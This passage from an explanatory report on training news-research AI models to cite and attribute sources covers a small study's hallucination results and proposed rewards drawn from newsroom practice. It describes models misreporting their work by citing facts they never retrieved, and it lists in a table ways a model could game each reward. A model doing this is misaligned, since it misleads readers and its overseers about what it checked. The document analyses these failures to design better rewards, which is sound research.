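Gemma could not process the second collection. Its other results are hard to reconcile, since a report whose claims are all supported should contain no hallucinations. The two measures presumably covered different statements.

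Almost every citation key belonged to a real passage, but valid citations did not rule out hallucination. GPT-OSS had no invalid citations and still had the worst hallucination score, because it often mentioned documents and facts it had not found in its search. Hagar and colleagues suspect that these came from its training, since AI's environmental impact is a common topic, unlike the paperwork of one golf course.

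The system had no step for correcting errors, so when it merged the separate reports, their false statements went into the final brief unchanged. Qwen, the most reliable of the three models, also added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation when it merged its reports on the golf course. The study is small, apparently with one run per model and collection, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. A newsroom using this design would have to check the final brief against the original passages rather than the system's own reports.

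These designs help readers, but they also make it harder to judge the model's honesty by its error rate. If software deletes every link to a page the model hasn't seen, the published answers will contain no such links, whether or not the model is honest. To assess the model itself, a tester would have to count the links to unseen pages before the software removes them.

### What newsroom practice could add to a reward

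The citation rewards described so far depend mainly on whether the cited source supports the claim. An answer that cited the *Harnwick Post*'s copy of the *Courier*'s story would get full credit, and one that stated Ana Roth's opinion as fact would not necessarily be penalized. Newsroom practice suggests three additions.

| Practice | What would earn credit | Status | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
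| Name the original | Finding and crediting the document that the cited page relies on | A related task tried for scientific papers | Name a likely origin, such as the police, without opening anything |
| Keep opinions attributed | Naming the person who holds each opinion | Proposal | Attribute everything, including undisputed facts |
| Say what was not checked | Stating a specific gap that the search record confirms | Proposal for citations; related methods tried | Put the same general warning on every answer |

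The closest attempt at the first is *ATTRICITE* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientific author cited. The model reads the passage around the citation, can use five kinds of search and reading actions, and must choose one of the papers it retrieves. It makes eight attempts per passage, and each earns an all-or-nothing reward. The search results leave out the paper that contains the passage, so the model can't find the answer in that paper's bibliography.

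Training a model to match the citations in published papers rewards it for agreeing with the author, who may have cited a review article instead of the study that made the discovery. News articles are better training material in one respect, because many carry the byline of the agency that wrote them, such as AFP. A developer could give a model a republished copy of an agency's article and reward it for crediting the agency. To prevent guessing, the developer should give the reward only if the model opened the original or the copy names it.

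For opinions, developers could use articles in which people have marked who said what, as Vincent and colleagues' students did. A judge would then check whether the answer attributes each opinion to the right source. A reward based on this check needs a penalty for unnecessary attribution. Otherwise, a model could attribute every fact, even writing "according to the *Courier*, Harnwick has a railway station." That would protect the model from blame, much as Tuchman thought quotation marks protected reporters, but it would make established facts look doubtful.

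Parts of the third practice already exist. Hagar and colleagues scored a search goal as met if the report either supported its findings or stated that a documented search had found no support. Qwen and GPT-OSS met all their goals on this measure, but it was a test score, not a training reward. OpenAI did train a model to report its own faults, in a separate "confession" after the answer.

A citation reward could bring this into the answer itself. It might add 1 point when the model makes a true and specific statement such as "I found no figures other than the police's," subtract 3 when it falsely says "I read the *Courier*'s article" when it had not, and give no points for general warnings. Software could check many of these statements against the search record, which would avoid most of the trouble with strict or lenient judges. This addition is also the most closely connected to honesty,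 because it rewards the model for describing its own work correctly, whether or not the answer is right. The main risk is that the model would leave claims unchecked to gain points for admitting it, so admitting a gap would have to add fewer points than checking the claim.
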